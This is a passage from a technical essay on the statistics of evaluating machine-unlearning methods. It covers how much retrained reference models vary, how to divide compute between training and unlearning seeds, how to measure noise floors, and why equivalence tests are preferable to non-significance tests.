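The method that is half a point off appears to match retraining perfectly when judged against the low reference, and the worst method ties with the best when judged against the high one. Agreement between methods judged against the same reference is therefore weak evidence. If ten methods all appear to forget slightly too much, the reference may have scored high on the forget set.

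Running each method more often does not help. If Ū is a method's average accuracy over many unlearned models, then

Var(Ū − R) = Var(Ū) + σ²

More unlearning seeds reduce only the first term, and Lanyon and colleagues show that they cannot remove all of it because the original models also vary. More training seeds would reduce the rest of that term, but σ² remains until the evaluator retrains again. For example, if 20 unlearned models have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the standard error of their average is about 0.04 points. A developer could report that as the error bar, even though the single retrained model used as the reference may easily be 0.5 points from the retraining mean.

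If a developer tunes a method against one retrained model and then evaluates it against the same model, the tuning can fit the method to that model's random error. The reported gap could then be nearly zero even if the retrained model is a full point from the mean across retrained models. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) searched for hyperparameters that brought each method's accuracy on the retain, forget and validation sets close to a retrained model's, while also making forget examples hard to distinguish from unseen ones. But it trained ten original and ten retrained models for each of nine combinations of dataset and architecture, so its results do not depend on a single run.

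### Weights, predictions and internal representations

Other metrics have the same problem, often more severely. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, recommended weight distance because, under certain assumptions, a small distance also limits many other differences between models. They warned that comparing with any one retrained model makes the measurement noisy, since rounding alone can produce different weights. In their experiments, weight distance also correlated only weakly with how likely a deleted example seemed to have been in the training data (−0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes).

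A large distance between two models' weights may mean very little. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) points out that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged but can move its weights arbitrarily far.

In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) trained face classifiers to recognise 105 celebrities and tested removing five of them, one at a time. They repeated this with ten seeds and trained new reference models for each. For classifiers trained from scratch, the average weight distance to the retrained model was between 31.5 and 32.3 for all six methods, but the accuracy gap on unseen photographs of the removed person ranged from 0 to 89 points. Most of the weight distance was probably the ordinary distance between two training runs, which comparing two retrained models could confirm. When training started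 from a shared pretrained checkpoint, the distances ranged from 34 to 105. Even then, the method with the smallest distance had an accuracy gap of 18 points.

Correct models don't agree on every prediction either. Two runs of Summers and Dinneen's recipe agreed on about 89% of test images, so an evaluator who required 95% agreement would reject a perfect unlearned model.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured this baseline for internal representations. They removed one class from an image classifier, trained ten retrained models as references, and held out another retrained model as a control. Their similarity score, centered kernel alignment, is 1 when two models represent a set of images in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. On the forget set, the control scored 0.800 on average against the ten references. The best unlearning method scored 0.630, and the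 original model 0.580. The best method therefore scored 0.17 below the retrained control. Its gap from a perfect score was 0.37, but even the control did not reach a perfect score.

Another check was whether unlearning moved the average representation in the same direction as retraining did, with a score of 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The control scored 0.956 on the forget set but only 0.543 on the retain set. Without that control, an evaluator might take a retain-set score of 0.54 as a sign of damage.

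### Two benchmarks with a single reference

Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) built *SALMUBench*, a benchmark for CLIP models, which match images with text. They trained two models from scratch on about 400 million image–text pairs. The "Compromised" model also trained on 60,000 pairs that link invented people to details such as phone numbers. The "Clean" model, trained without these pairs, provides the target for all the forgetting metrics.

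Training took about 65 hours on 128 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, so using a single reference is understandable. A fixed public target also lets other developers compare their methods without training at that scale. Selvas-Sala and colleagues gave both models the same seed so that only the sensitive data would make them differ, but a shared seed cannot ensure this because the extra pairs change the batches.

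The Clean model also isn't strictly a retrained model, because it saw none of the sensitive pairs. The forget set contains only about half of those pairs, and the benchmark checks that methods preserve the other half. A model retrained for this request would have seen that other half. As a reference, the Clean model may therefore have a systematic error as well as a random one.

To check that the targets were stable, Selvas-Sala and colleagues compared the Clean model with an independent CLIP model that other developers had trained on a different dataset:

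| What the metric measures on the forget set | Clean | Independent | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an image's caption among 2,001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.236 |
| Similarity of image and caption | 0.142 | 0.149 | 0.322 |
| Telling true pairs from shuffled ones | 0.602 | 0.632 | 0.951 |
| Naming the person in an image | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.084 |
| Similarity of image and bare name plus detail | 0.151 | 0.169 | 0.183 |

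The first row supports their view that the targets are stable. The two models without the sensitive data differ by 0.003, while the Compromised model is 0.235 above the Clean one. But in the last row, those two models differ by 0.018, more than half the distance from Clean to Compromised. These figures show that one reference can be adequate for one metric and poor for another, although they reflect differences between the datasets as well as run-to-run noise.

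On three of the five metrics in the main comparison of nine methods, replacing the Clean model with the independent one also changes which method comes closest to the target. One of these metrics measures how well a model tells true pairs from shuffled ones. Against the Clean model, two methods that Selvas-Sala and colleagues describe as catastrophically damaging tie for first on it. Against the independent model, Descent to Delete, a much less damaging method, comes first.

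In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) compared 234 unlearned models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. For each combination of base model and question set, they fine-tuned one original model and one retrained model, both with seed 42. They used three unlearning seeds for two of the three base models, but these seeds changed only the unlearning run. Their main score adds the accuracy gaps on the forget and retain sets.

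Each forget set has 100 questions, so one borderline answer changes the retrained model's reference score by a point. The original models scored 18 to 21 points above the retrained ones on the forget sets. An error of a point or two in the reference would therefore not overturn the finding that aggressive unlearning overshoots badly, but it could change the ranking of methods with similar results.

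Another of their findings is harder to interpret with only one reference. Of the 170 unlearned models that kept good accuracy on the retain set, 132 were closer to the retrained model than the original was in accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in internal activations. The original and retrained models shared a seed, so they probably began fine-tuning with the same initial values, which may have kept them unusually close together. A second model retrained with seed 43 might also be farther from the first than the original is, and then a correct model would fail this comparison. Testing a held-out retrained model would show whether this happens. Yong and colleagues used one, and it was closer to their references than the original model was.

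Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their retrained model is not the only valid target. They studied fine-tuned knowledge because this made it feasible to train a matching reference, which they did on one consumer graphics card. Training more references would have multiplied that work. Andreou and colleagues note that retraining takes up most of the total running time when an evaluation covers many forget sets or seeds.

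### Why a non-significant test is not a match

Selvas-Sala and colleagues also run significance tests over individual examples. They treat a p-value of 0.05 or more as ideal, taking it to mean that a method has perfectly reached its target. But a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

For right-or-wrong answers, they use McNemar's test, which counts the examples that only one of the two models gets right. Suppose an unlearned model and a reference disagree on 50 of the 1,000 forget examples. Any accuracy gap below about 1.4 points would be non-significant, and a model that is truly 1.0 point too accurate would get this "ideal" result in about 78% of draws of the reference. With only 100 examples and five disagreements, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even if the same model is right on all five, so no method could fail.

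With enough examples, the test can instead reject a model that has unlearned correctly. For similarity scores, the benchmark uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. On the 30,468 pairs in the forget set, a difference of about 1.1 percentage points is significant, and two correct models could plausibly differ by that much. In the main results, all nine methods differ significantly from the target on every forgetting metric, although four of them match its score for finding captions to three decimal places.

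These tests treat both models as fixed, so they account for the choice of examples but not the choice of retrained model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the margin from the choice of questions. A test at the 5% level will reject about a third of correct models if the difference between two correct models has twice the standard deviation the test assumes. Some language-model benchmarks use a similar p-value as their main forgetting score. For evidence that two models match, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which starts from the largest difference they would accept.

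### When one reference is enough

If retrained models barely vary on a metric, one of them may be enough. The clearest case is the removal of a whole class. A model that never trained on a class does not learn to predict it, so its accuracy on that class should be zero whatever the seed. Yong and colleagues' held-out model scored 0.00%. Its similarity score was 0.800, however, so one reference would still be inadequate for comparing internal representations.

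A single reference can also be enough when the methods' errors are much larger than the reference's. When Lanyon and colleagues removed whole classes from image classifiers, one method's accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across training seeds, and another's had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Retrained models typically varied much less. Then, training more original models would improve the evaluation more than training a second reference.

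Average accuracy on a large test set is often stable too. If it varied as little as it did across Jordan's image classifiers, one retrained model would be enough to show that a method lowers test accuracy by five points, but not to rank two methods that differ by 0.1 points. Jordan's BERT-Large runs showed that this stability does not hold for every training recipe.

One retrained model cannot show how much retrained models vary. Estimating that variation requires earlier runs of the same recipe, a formula such as Jordan's, or at least one more retrained model. Two models give only a rough estimate and can be similar by chance, but a large difference between them shows that a single reference model is not enough.

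## Planning how many models to train and unlearn

An evaluator with compute for more runs can train more original models, run the unlearning method more times on each, or retrain more reference models. The best mix depends on how much the results of each kind of run vary and how much compute each run takes. Lanyon and colleagues worked out the best mix of original models and unlearning runs, and a similar calculation covers retrained models.

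### Splitting the variance between two seeds

Suppose an evaluator trains I original models, each with its own training seed, and runs the unlearning method J times on each, with a new unlearning seed every time. They measure accuracy on the forget set for all I × J unlearned models and take the average, Ū. If the seeds are independent,

Var(Ū) = (σ²train + σ²unlearn/J) / I

Here σ²unlearn is the average variance among unlearned models that start from the same original model. σ²train is the variance across original models after averaging each one's results over infinitely many unlearning seeds.

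The formula expands to σ²train/I + σ²unlearn/(IJ). The second term depends only on the total number of unlearned models, IJ, while the first shrinks only when the evaluator trains more original models, I. For a fixed number of unlearned models, one unlearning run per original model is therefore always at least as precise as several. The only reason to run several is that unlearning usually takes much less compute than training.

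The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variance comes from the training seed:

ρ = σ²train / (σ²train + σ²unlearn)

It is also the correlation between two unlearned models that share an original model. At ρ = 1, extra unlearning seeds add no information.

You can estimate both variances from a small pilot with at least two original models and two unlearning runs on each. In the earlier example with three kinds of seed, the unlearned models scored 84% and 85% with training seed 1, and 90% and 91% with training seed 2. The variance within each pair is 0.5, so the estimate of σ²unlearn is 0.5. The pair averages, 84.5 and 90.5, have a variance of 18. Some of that variance comes from the unlearning seeds, so the estimate of σ²train is 18 − 0.5/2 = 17.75, and ρ is about 0.97. Two training seeds give only a very rough estimate.

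Costs determine the best J. Let c_train be the cost of training an original model, and c_unlearn the cost of one unlearning run, including testing the result. A budget C then pays for C/(c_train + J·c_unlearn) original models. Substituting this for I and minimising the variance gives

J* = √[(c_train/c_unlearn) · (σ²unlearn/σ²train)] = √[(c_train/c_unlearn) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The evaluator rounds J* to a whole number, with a minimum of one. If training costs 100 times as much as unlearning, the best choice is ten unlearning runs per original model when ρ is 0.5, and two when ρ is 0.97, as in the pilot. The budget C does not appear in the formula, so a larger budget should pay for more original models, with the same number of unlearning runs on each.

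### Results for image classifiers

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-20, which sorts the same images into 20 broader classes. They used 75 training seeds with ten unlearning seeds each, which gave 750 unlearned models for every combination of method and forgotten class.

One of the methods was UNSIR, which trains the model on noise designed to damage the forgotten class and then repairs it with retained images. When UNSIR removed whole classes, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 across training seeds and 22.9 across unlearning seeds, in squared percentage points. An evaluator who wants ten unlearned models could get them in two ways:

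One training seed, ten unlearning seeds: √(38.6 + 22.9/10) ≈ 6.4 points

Ten training seeds, one unlearning seed each: √((38.6 + 22.9)/10) ≈ 2.5 points

These are the standard errors of the average. The evaluator who used one training seed would not see the larger error, because the ten results vary only with the unlearning seed. The standard error calculated from those results would be √(22.9/10), or about 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the true figure.

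Lanyon and colleagues also removed subclasses, which are narrower groups within a class, while the model still had to recognise the class itself. The next table gives their average variances for accuracy on the forgotten subclass. The last column shows how many training seeds, and how many unlearning seeds per training seed, they calculated were needed for a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point.

| Method | Variance across training seeds | Variance across unlearning seeds | Average ρ | Seeds for ±1 point |
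|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 27 × 1 |
| SSD, deterministic | 295.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,134 × 1 |
| LFSSD, deterministic | 43.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 168 × 1 |
| UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 0.48 | 160 × 3 |
| Bad Teacher | 7.6 | 12.0 | 0.39 | 43 × 4 |
| Random Labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 0.18 | 56 × 5 |

SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, and LFSSD is a variant of it. The original code averages gradients within each batch before squaring them, so the result depends on how the images are grouped into batches. Lanyon and colleagues rewrote both methods to remove this dependence. The unlearning is now deterministic, so all of the variance comes from the training seed. Unlearning one original model with ten different seeds would therefore give an apparent error of zero, even though SSD's standard deviation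 across training seeds is about 17 points.

Making SSD deterministic reduced its variance on retained classes from 22.7 to 0.6 but increased its variance on the forgotten subclass from 6.2 to 295.1. Lanyon and colleagues did not retune the method's settings after changing the code, which may explain part of the increase.

For Random Labels, which trains the model on forget images with randomly chosen wrong labels, most of the variance comes from the unlearning seed instead. Even so, ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each would give a lower standard error (2.2 points) than one training seed with ten unlearning seeds (3.4 points).

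For most of the methods, measuring accuracy on the retained classes takes far fewer runs than measuring it on the forgotten subclass. Lanyon and colleagues calculated that one original model with three or four unlearning runs would give an interval of ±0.5 points on the retained classes for Bad Teacher and Random Labels. The exceptions are SSD and LFSSD with their original code, which need more runs for the retained classes. For an interval of ±1 point, SSD needs 92 training seeds for the retained classes and 27 for the forgotten subclass, while LFSSD needs 43 for the retained classes and one for the forgotten subclass. An evaluator who reports several metrics should therefore base the number of runs on the metric that varies most, which depends on the method.

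The problem also occurs outside image tasks. In an experiment with a model that ranks search results, one training seed with ten unlearning seeds showed much less spread than ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found something similar for ordinary comparisons between learning algorithms. Letting more sources of randomness vary between runs brought an imperfect estimate closer to the ideal one, while using 51 times less compute than the ideal estimate required.

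### Limits of these figures

Lanyon and colleagues measured "forget accuracy" on test images of the forgotten class, which no model had trained on. Accuracy on the forget set itself could vary by a different amount, especially if the forget set is made up of scattered examples instead of a class. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so one image changes the accuracy by a full percentage point.

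The variance differs widely between classes. UNSIR's variance across training seeds, for example, averages 32.2, with a standard deviation of 27.0 across the forgotten subclasses. A pilot on one forget set may therefore give a poor estimate of the variance for another.

The seed counts in the last column of the table assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is not true when accuracies cluster near 0% or 100%. Suppose a method forgets a class completely with nine original models in ten but leaves 60% accuracy on that class with the tenth. The variance is 324, close to the figure for deterministic SSD. An evaluator using ten training seeds would miss the bad case about 35% of the time, and would then report an accuracy of 0% with an error bar of zero. For results like these, showing every run is better than giving an average with an error bar.

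The published times are also inconsistent. According to the caption, each unlearning time includes 180 seconds for evaluation, but the listed times are as low as 3 seconds for Bad Teacher and 25 for UNSIR. The recommended seed counts fit only if the 180 seconds are added. For Random Labels, the listed times of 990 seconds for training and 20 for unlearning would make J* about 15. Raising the unlearning time to 200 seconds lowers J* to about 5, the number Lanyon and colleagues recommend. Evaluators should measure their own times anyway, since these depend on the hardware and the length of the tests.

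### How many models to retrain

If the evaluator also trains R independent retrained models, with variance σ²retrain and average accuracy R̄, the variance of the gap between the two averages is

Var(Ū − R̄) = (σ²train + σ²unlearn/J)/I + σ²retrain/R

For a fixed budget, the best ratio of original to retrained models is

I/R = √[(σ²train + σ²unlearn/J)/σ²retrain] · √[c_retrain/(c_train + J·c_unlearn)]

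Retraining takes about as much compute as training an original model, and unlearning usually adds little, so the second factor is often close to 1. When it is, the evaluator should divide the runs roughly in proportion to the two standard deviations.

Lanyon and colleagues found that retrained models usually vary less than unlearned ones, so most of the compute should go on original models. Results in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) show the same pattern. When the forget set was 1% of the data, accuracy on it was 75.18 ± 1.22% for retrained models and 75.63 ± 4.69% for models fine-tuned on the retain set. The averages are close even though the spread is nearly four times as large for the fine-tuned models. If the figures after ± are standard deviations and the compute per model is similar, the best plan would be to train nearly four original models for every retrained one.

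An unlearning method that reduces accuracy to zero every time has no variance, even if retrained models score anywhere from 40% to 50%. The retrained models are then the only source of noise, so the evaluator needs more of them. For accuracy on a removed class, however, one retrained model is enough.

One set of original models can be reused for every method and forget set, but each forget set needs its own retrained models. If an evaluator tests five forget sets, each accounts for only a fifth of the compute used to train the original models. This favours training more original models and running unlearning fewer times on each. Triantafillou and colleagues also tested schemes that reuse models to save compute.

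### What difference the runs can detect

The standard error also determines how large a gap the evaluation is likely to detect. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained 50 image classifiers for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The standard deviation of test accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points.

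With ten runs in each group, that comes to about 0.16 points at the low end of Huang's range and 0.86 at the high end. With UNSIR's variances, ten training seeds would be enough to detect only gaps of about 7 points or more, even if the retraining average were known exactly. A number of runs that is ample for test accuracy can therefore be too small for forgetting.

Huang uses Welch intervals, which suit a comparison between unlearned and retrained models because they allow the two groups to have different variances. An evaluator with J unlearning runs for each of I original models should average the runs from each original model and treat the I averages as the data. Counting all I × J results as independent would make the interval too narrow.

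Huang also tried to reduce the number of runs needed by using training logs. If models with a high validation loss early in training tend to finish with lower accuracy, correcting for the early loss should remove some noise. With 50 runs per group, the correction narrowed eight of nine confidence intervals, by at most 8.8%. With ten runs per group, it widened all nine, because ten runs were too few to estimate the correction well. It is therefore unlikely to help an evaluator who can train only a few models.

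### Ten seeds in a large benchmark

Cadet and colleagues compared 18 unlearning methods using ten training seeds and one unlearning run per original model, which is the more precise of the two ten-model designs above. They found that a method's performance could vary across seeds and architectures even with the same settings and forget set, and they recommend comparing methods over several original models.

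Using multiple seeds also exposed failures. Cadet and colleagues counted a method as failed unless it produced a usable model from each of the ten original models. Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, failed in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, and a method based on influence functions failed in six. If a method fails on one original model in ten, testing it with one training seed has a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and testing it with ten has a 65% chance. Averaging only the successful runs would make such a method look better than it is.

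Their main tables give averages without error bars, so it is hard to tell which small differences are real. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, retrained models classified 55% of the forget set correctly, and three methods came within about a percentage point of that. If the results varied as much as those of the fine-tuned models in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, averaging over ten seeds would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points, too large to rank the three methods.

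Another result shows why averages over seeds need a retrained baseline. Cadet and colleagues ran a membership inference attack that used each image's loss to predict whether it came from the forget set or the test set. On retrained ResNet-18 models, the attack was right about half the time, as expected for models that had never trained on the forget set. Yet it correctly identified 10% of the forget images with all ten seeds, compared with the 0.1% expected if each prediction were an independent coin toss. The attack evidently classifies some images as forget-set images whatever the seed, so repeated success on the same image does not prove that an unlearned model retains information about it.

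For each method and each combination of dataset and architecture, Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings and then ran the best one on the ten original models. Tuning therefore accounted for 300 of every 310 unlearned models in the benchmark.

### Pairing runs by seed

Both Cadet and colleagues and *AI Engram* used the same seeds for original and retrained models. *AI Engram* gives fairness as the reason. Independent seeds would be just as fair, because either way each model is a random draw from the right distribution. The possible advantage of sharing seeds is a smaller variance. With n pairs, the variance of the gap is

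Var(Ū − R̄) = (σ²U + σ²R − 2r·σU·σR) / n

where σ²U is the variance of the unlearned result for one training seed, σ²R is the variance of the retrained result, and r is the correlation between the two results when they share a seed. If r is positive, seeds that give high accuracy after unlearning tend to do so after retraining too, and part of the noise cancels. If r is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged, and if r is negative, pairing increases it.

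Pairing runs by seed can make estimates much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared economic simulations with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the 95% interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the same runs were treated as independent. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, paired runs give the same precision as ten times as many independent runs.

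Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because each seed led the simulation towards a particular tax policy, which changed only slightly when a basic income was added. Neural networks trained from scratch may not behave this way. Removing the forget set changes the batches, so an original and a retrained model that share a seed may end up little more alike than two unrelated runs.

In Jordan's long training runs, seeds that scored higher on one half of the test set did not tend to score higher on the other half, so there is little reason to expect a seed's advantage to persist when the training data changes. Pairing models by seed is more promising after short fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint.

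Even when their results are correlated, pairing unlearned and retrained models helps less if the unlearned ones vary much more. With r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two standard deviations are equal, but reduces it by only about 27% if they are 6.8 points for the unlearned models and 2 for the retrained ones.

Pairing also has a small drawback in that the usual paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom, because it estimates the noise from the n differences alone. With five pairs and no correlation, the 95% interval is typically about 20% wider than an ordinary two-group interval with equal variances. The evaluator can estimate r from the pairs, but with ten pairs a correlation below about 0.63 is not significant at the 5% level. Unless earlier runs have shown a clear correlation, independent seeds are the simpler choice.

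### A small budget, worked through

Suppose an evaluator wants to test UNSIR on a subclass and has enough compute for 12 training runs. Training and retraining a model take the same amount of compute, and an unlearning run with its evaluation takes 0.2 times as much. The variances are 32.2 across training seeds and 27.7 across unlearning seeds, as in the table above, and the evaluator expects retrained models to have a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4.

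The first formula gives J* = √(5 × 27.7/32.2) ≈ 2.1, so the evaluator plans two unlearning runs per original model. The best ratio of original to retrained models is then about 2.9. Several ways to spend the budget come out as follows:

| Original models | Unlearning runs on each | Retrained models | Cost | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
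| 9 | 1 | 1 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 11.4 | 3.0 |

With a single original model, adding eight retrained models triples the compute and barely reduces the error. The plan with seven original and two retrained models is the most precise, but the last plan is almost as precise and includes a third retrained model. The extra retrained model is useful because the evaluator also needs to estimate how much retrained models vary.

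The evaluator can plan the runs in stages. Two original models with two unlearning runs each, plus two retrained models, take 4.8 units and give a first estimate of all three variances. These runs still count towards the final result. If the retrained models vary more than expected, the evaluator can use more of the remaining 7.2 units for retraining.

With a standard error of 3.0 points, the smallest gap the evaluation would reliably detect is about 8.4 points, or somewhat more after accounting for the small number of runs. It would reliably catch a method that leaves accuracy on the subclass 15 points too high, but not one that leaves it 3 points too high. Testing a second method on the same six original models would add only 2.4 units. Tuning could take far more, since a search over 300 settings at 0.2 units each would use 60 units, five times the entire budget.

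## Measuring the noise floor and setting a tolerance

The noise floor is the metric value an evaluator measures when comparing two models retrained with the same recipe. It shows how far apart two correct models usually are. The evaluator also has to choose a tolerance, which is the largest departure from the retraining distribution that counts as a pass.

### The procedure

Measuring the noise floor and placing unlearned models against it takes five steps:

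1. Fix the training recipe, including details such as batch size and number of steps. Small changes can matter. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a statistical test that distinguished the reference from models retrained on the same data with another batch size or half as many steps, even with an allowance of ε = 0.1.
2. Train R retrained models, each with its own retraining seed.
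3. Compute the metric for every pair of retrained models. R models give R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models give 45.
4. Hold out each retrained model in turn and score it against the others, exactly as if it were an unlearned model.
5. Score the unlearned models against the retrained ones in the same way, and see where they fall among the held-out scores. The unlearned models should come from several original models because, as Lanyon and colleagues showed, extra unlearning seeds cannot replace training seeds.

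The fourth step matters when a score is an average over several references. The average varies less than the score for a single pair, so the range of single-pair scores is too wide to judge it by. The held-out scores are also averages, so comparing against them is fair.

Ranking the scores requires no assumption about their distribution. If an unlearned model is correct, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with ten retrained models, so it will come last one time in eleven. This is exact only if the evaluator scores each of the eleven models against the other ten. With ten references, coming last is therefore only weak evidence against a single unlearned model. With 19 references, a correct model would come last 5% of the time.

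The procedure doesn't have to take much compute. Yong and colleagues retrained ten image classifiers in about 59 minutes on an A100 GPU, and used the same ten to judge seven unlearning methods on six measures of internal representations.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 measurements

Ten retrained models form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in nine of them. One unusual model therefore affects a fifth of the data.

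In the earlier example, the retrained models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the average gap between two models was 0.56 points. An evaluator who estimated that average from 45 pairs and treated them as independent would report a standard error of about 0.06 points. The correct figure is about 0.14 because some pairs share a model, so the 45 pairs give about as much information as ten pairs with no model in common.

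Yong and colleagues resample models instead of pairs. They draw a new group of ten from their ten retrained models 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculate the range of pairwise scores each time. A model's "outside rate" is the share of these ranges that exclude its score. A rate of at least 95% counts as a detected mismatch, a rate of at most 5% as no mismatch detected, and anything between as inconclusive. Anyone copying this method should leave out pairs that match a model with its own duplicate, since those would look like perfect matches. On average, they make up a tenth of the pairs in each resample.

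On the forget set, similarity of internal representations ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. The held-out retrained model's 0.800 falls inside this range, and the best unlearning method's 0.630 is so far below it that the exact number of references hardly matters. Six of the seven methods showed a detected mismatch on every measure. The seventh, POUR-P, showed one on all but two measures, where the result was inconclusive. One of these was similarity on the retain set, where POUR-P scored 0.915 and the range began at 0.914.

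The held-out model was itself inconclusive on one of the six measures, with an outside rate of 18%. This is not surprising, because if six measures were independent and each had a correct 95% range, a correct model would fall outside at least one range about 26% of the time. Even a perfect method can therefore be expected to miss occasionally when an evaluator reports many metrics.

### Scores that retraining itself does not reach

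*AI Engram* reports the noise floor in the same table as its results. Its retrained models scored 0.999 against each other on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100, using Zhao and colleagues' combined accuracy measure, where 1 is a perfect match.

The second figure corresponds to accuracy gaps totaling about 1.5 points. The forget set was a whole class, on which every retrained model should score zero, so the gaps presumably came from the retain and test sets. A forget set of scattered examples would add its own noise and lower the score further.

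The best version of the paper's own method scored 0.015 below retraining on CIFAR-10 but only 0.002 below it on CIFAR-100. Without these baselines, the method would seem equally successful on both datasets, because it scored 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on CIFAR-100.

Another version scored 0.988 on CIFAR-100, higher than retraining's 0.985. The table prints each method's distance from the retrained score, so this version counts as 0.003 away from the target rather than as an improvement on retraining. The table gives no spread for the retrained score. Five seeds give at most ten overlapping pairs for calculating it, so distances of 0.002 and 0.003 are too close to rank.

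### What a few references can show

For a metric such as accuracy, which each model has on its own, the evaluator can calculate where one more retrained model would probably fall. If accuracies are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval is

R̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/R)

Here R̄ is the average of the R retrained models, s is their sample standard deviation, and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's variation and 1/R for the error in the average. The factor t allows for the error in s, which is large when R is small.

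| Retrained models | 95% prediction interval | Width if s = 0.5 points | New models within ±2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±15.6s | ±7.8 points | 65% |
| 3 | ±5.0s | ±2.5 points | 77% |
| 5 | ±3.0s | ±1.5 points | 86% |
| 10 | ±2.4s | ±1.2 points | 91% |
| 20 | ±2.1s | ±1.1 points | 93% |

The last column shows how often an evaluator would reject a correct model by using two sample standard deviations regardless of the number of references. With three references, this would happen 23% of the time. Going from three references to five narrows the interval far more than going from ten to twenty.

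The formula assumes a normal distribution, and a few failed runs can make that assumption wrong. For example, the loss spiked in two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten largest language models. A cruder method uses the range from the lowest to the highest score among the R retrained models. For any continuous distribution, this range covers a new model's score with probability (R − 1)/(R + 1), which is 50% for three retrained models, 82% for ten and 95% for 39.

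A prediction interval built from a few references can be too wide to establish that an unlearned model passes. With three references and s = 0.5, a model that is 2 points too accurate would fall inside the interval, and the evaluator could widen it further by training only two references. Yong and colleagues therefore treat a score outside their ranges as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't take a score inside them as proof that the model has forgotten.

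### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest difference they would accept. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the method differs from retraining by at least m unless the data show otherwise. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses the signed difference d between the average accuracies of the unlearned and retrained models. One tests the hypothesis d ≥ m, and the other tests d ≤ −m. The method passes if the data rule out both at the 5% level.

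This is the same as calculating a 90% confidence interval for d and checking that it lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests uses 5% in one tail. The method fails if the whole interval lies outside that range, and the result is inconclusive if only part of it does.

Suppose the margin is 1.0 point, the observed difference is 0.3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5:

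| Models in each group | 90% interval | Equivalence test | Ordinary t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.57 to 1.17 | No verdict | p = 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.09 to 0.69 | Pass | p = 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.08 to 0.52 | Pass | p = 0.02 |

With three models in each group, the ordinary t-test finds no significant difference, but the data are compatible with a difference of more than a point, so the equivalence test is inconclusive. With 30 models in each group, the t-test finds a significant difference, but the method passes the equivalence test because the difference, though real, is smaller than the evaluator cares about.

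When a TOST p-value is above 0.05, the test has failed to establish equivalence, but it has not shown that the models differ by more than the margin. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used TOST to test whether unlearning returned language models to their state before fine-tuning. None of the comparisons on the retain set established equivalence, and the paper concludes that equivalence "is therefore rejected". Yet on one Dutch measure of narrative voice, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well within the margin of 0.1, so the data were probably too noisy to settle the question. The similarity of English plots dropped much further, from 0.98 to 0.79, with a TOST p-value of about 0.94. Even this falls slightly short of showing a difference larger than the margin, because the one-sided test for that would have a p-value of about 0.06.

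If a method has to pass on every one of several metrics, the evaluator can run each test at the 5% level without a correction, because each added metric makes a false pass harder. Adding metrics also lowers power, since a correct method has more tests and so more chances to fail one.

TOST on averages also ignores the spread across models, so a method whose models vary too little can still pass. Checking the spread takes more runs. With ten models in each group and identical sample standard deviations, the 95% interval for the ratio of the true standard deviations is still 0.5 to 2.

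### The dispute over the margin

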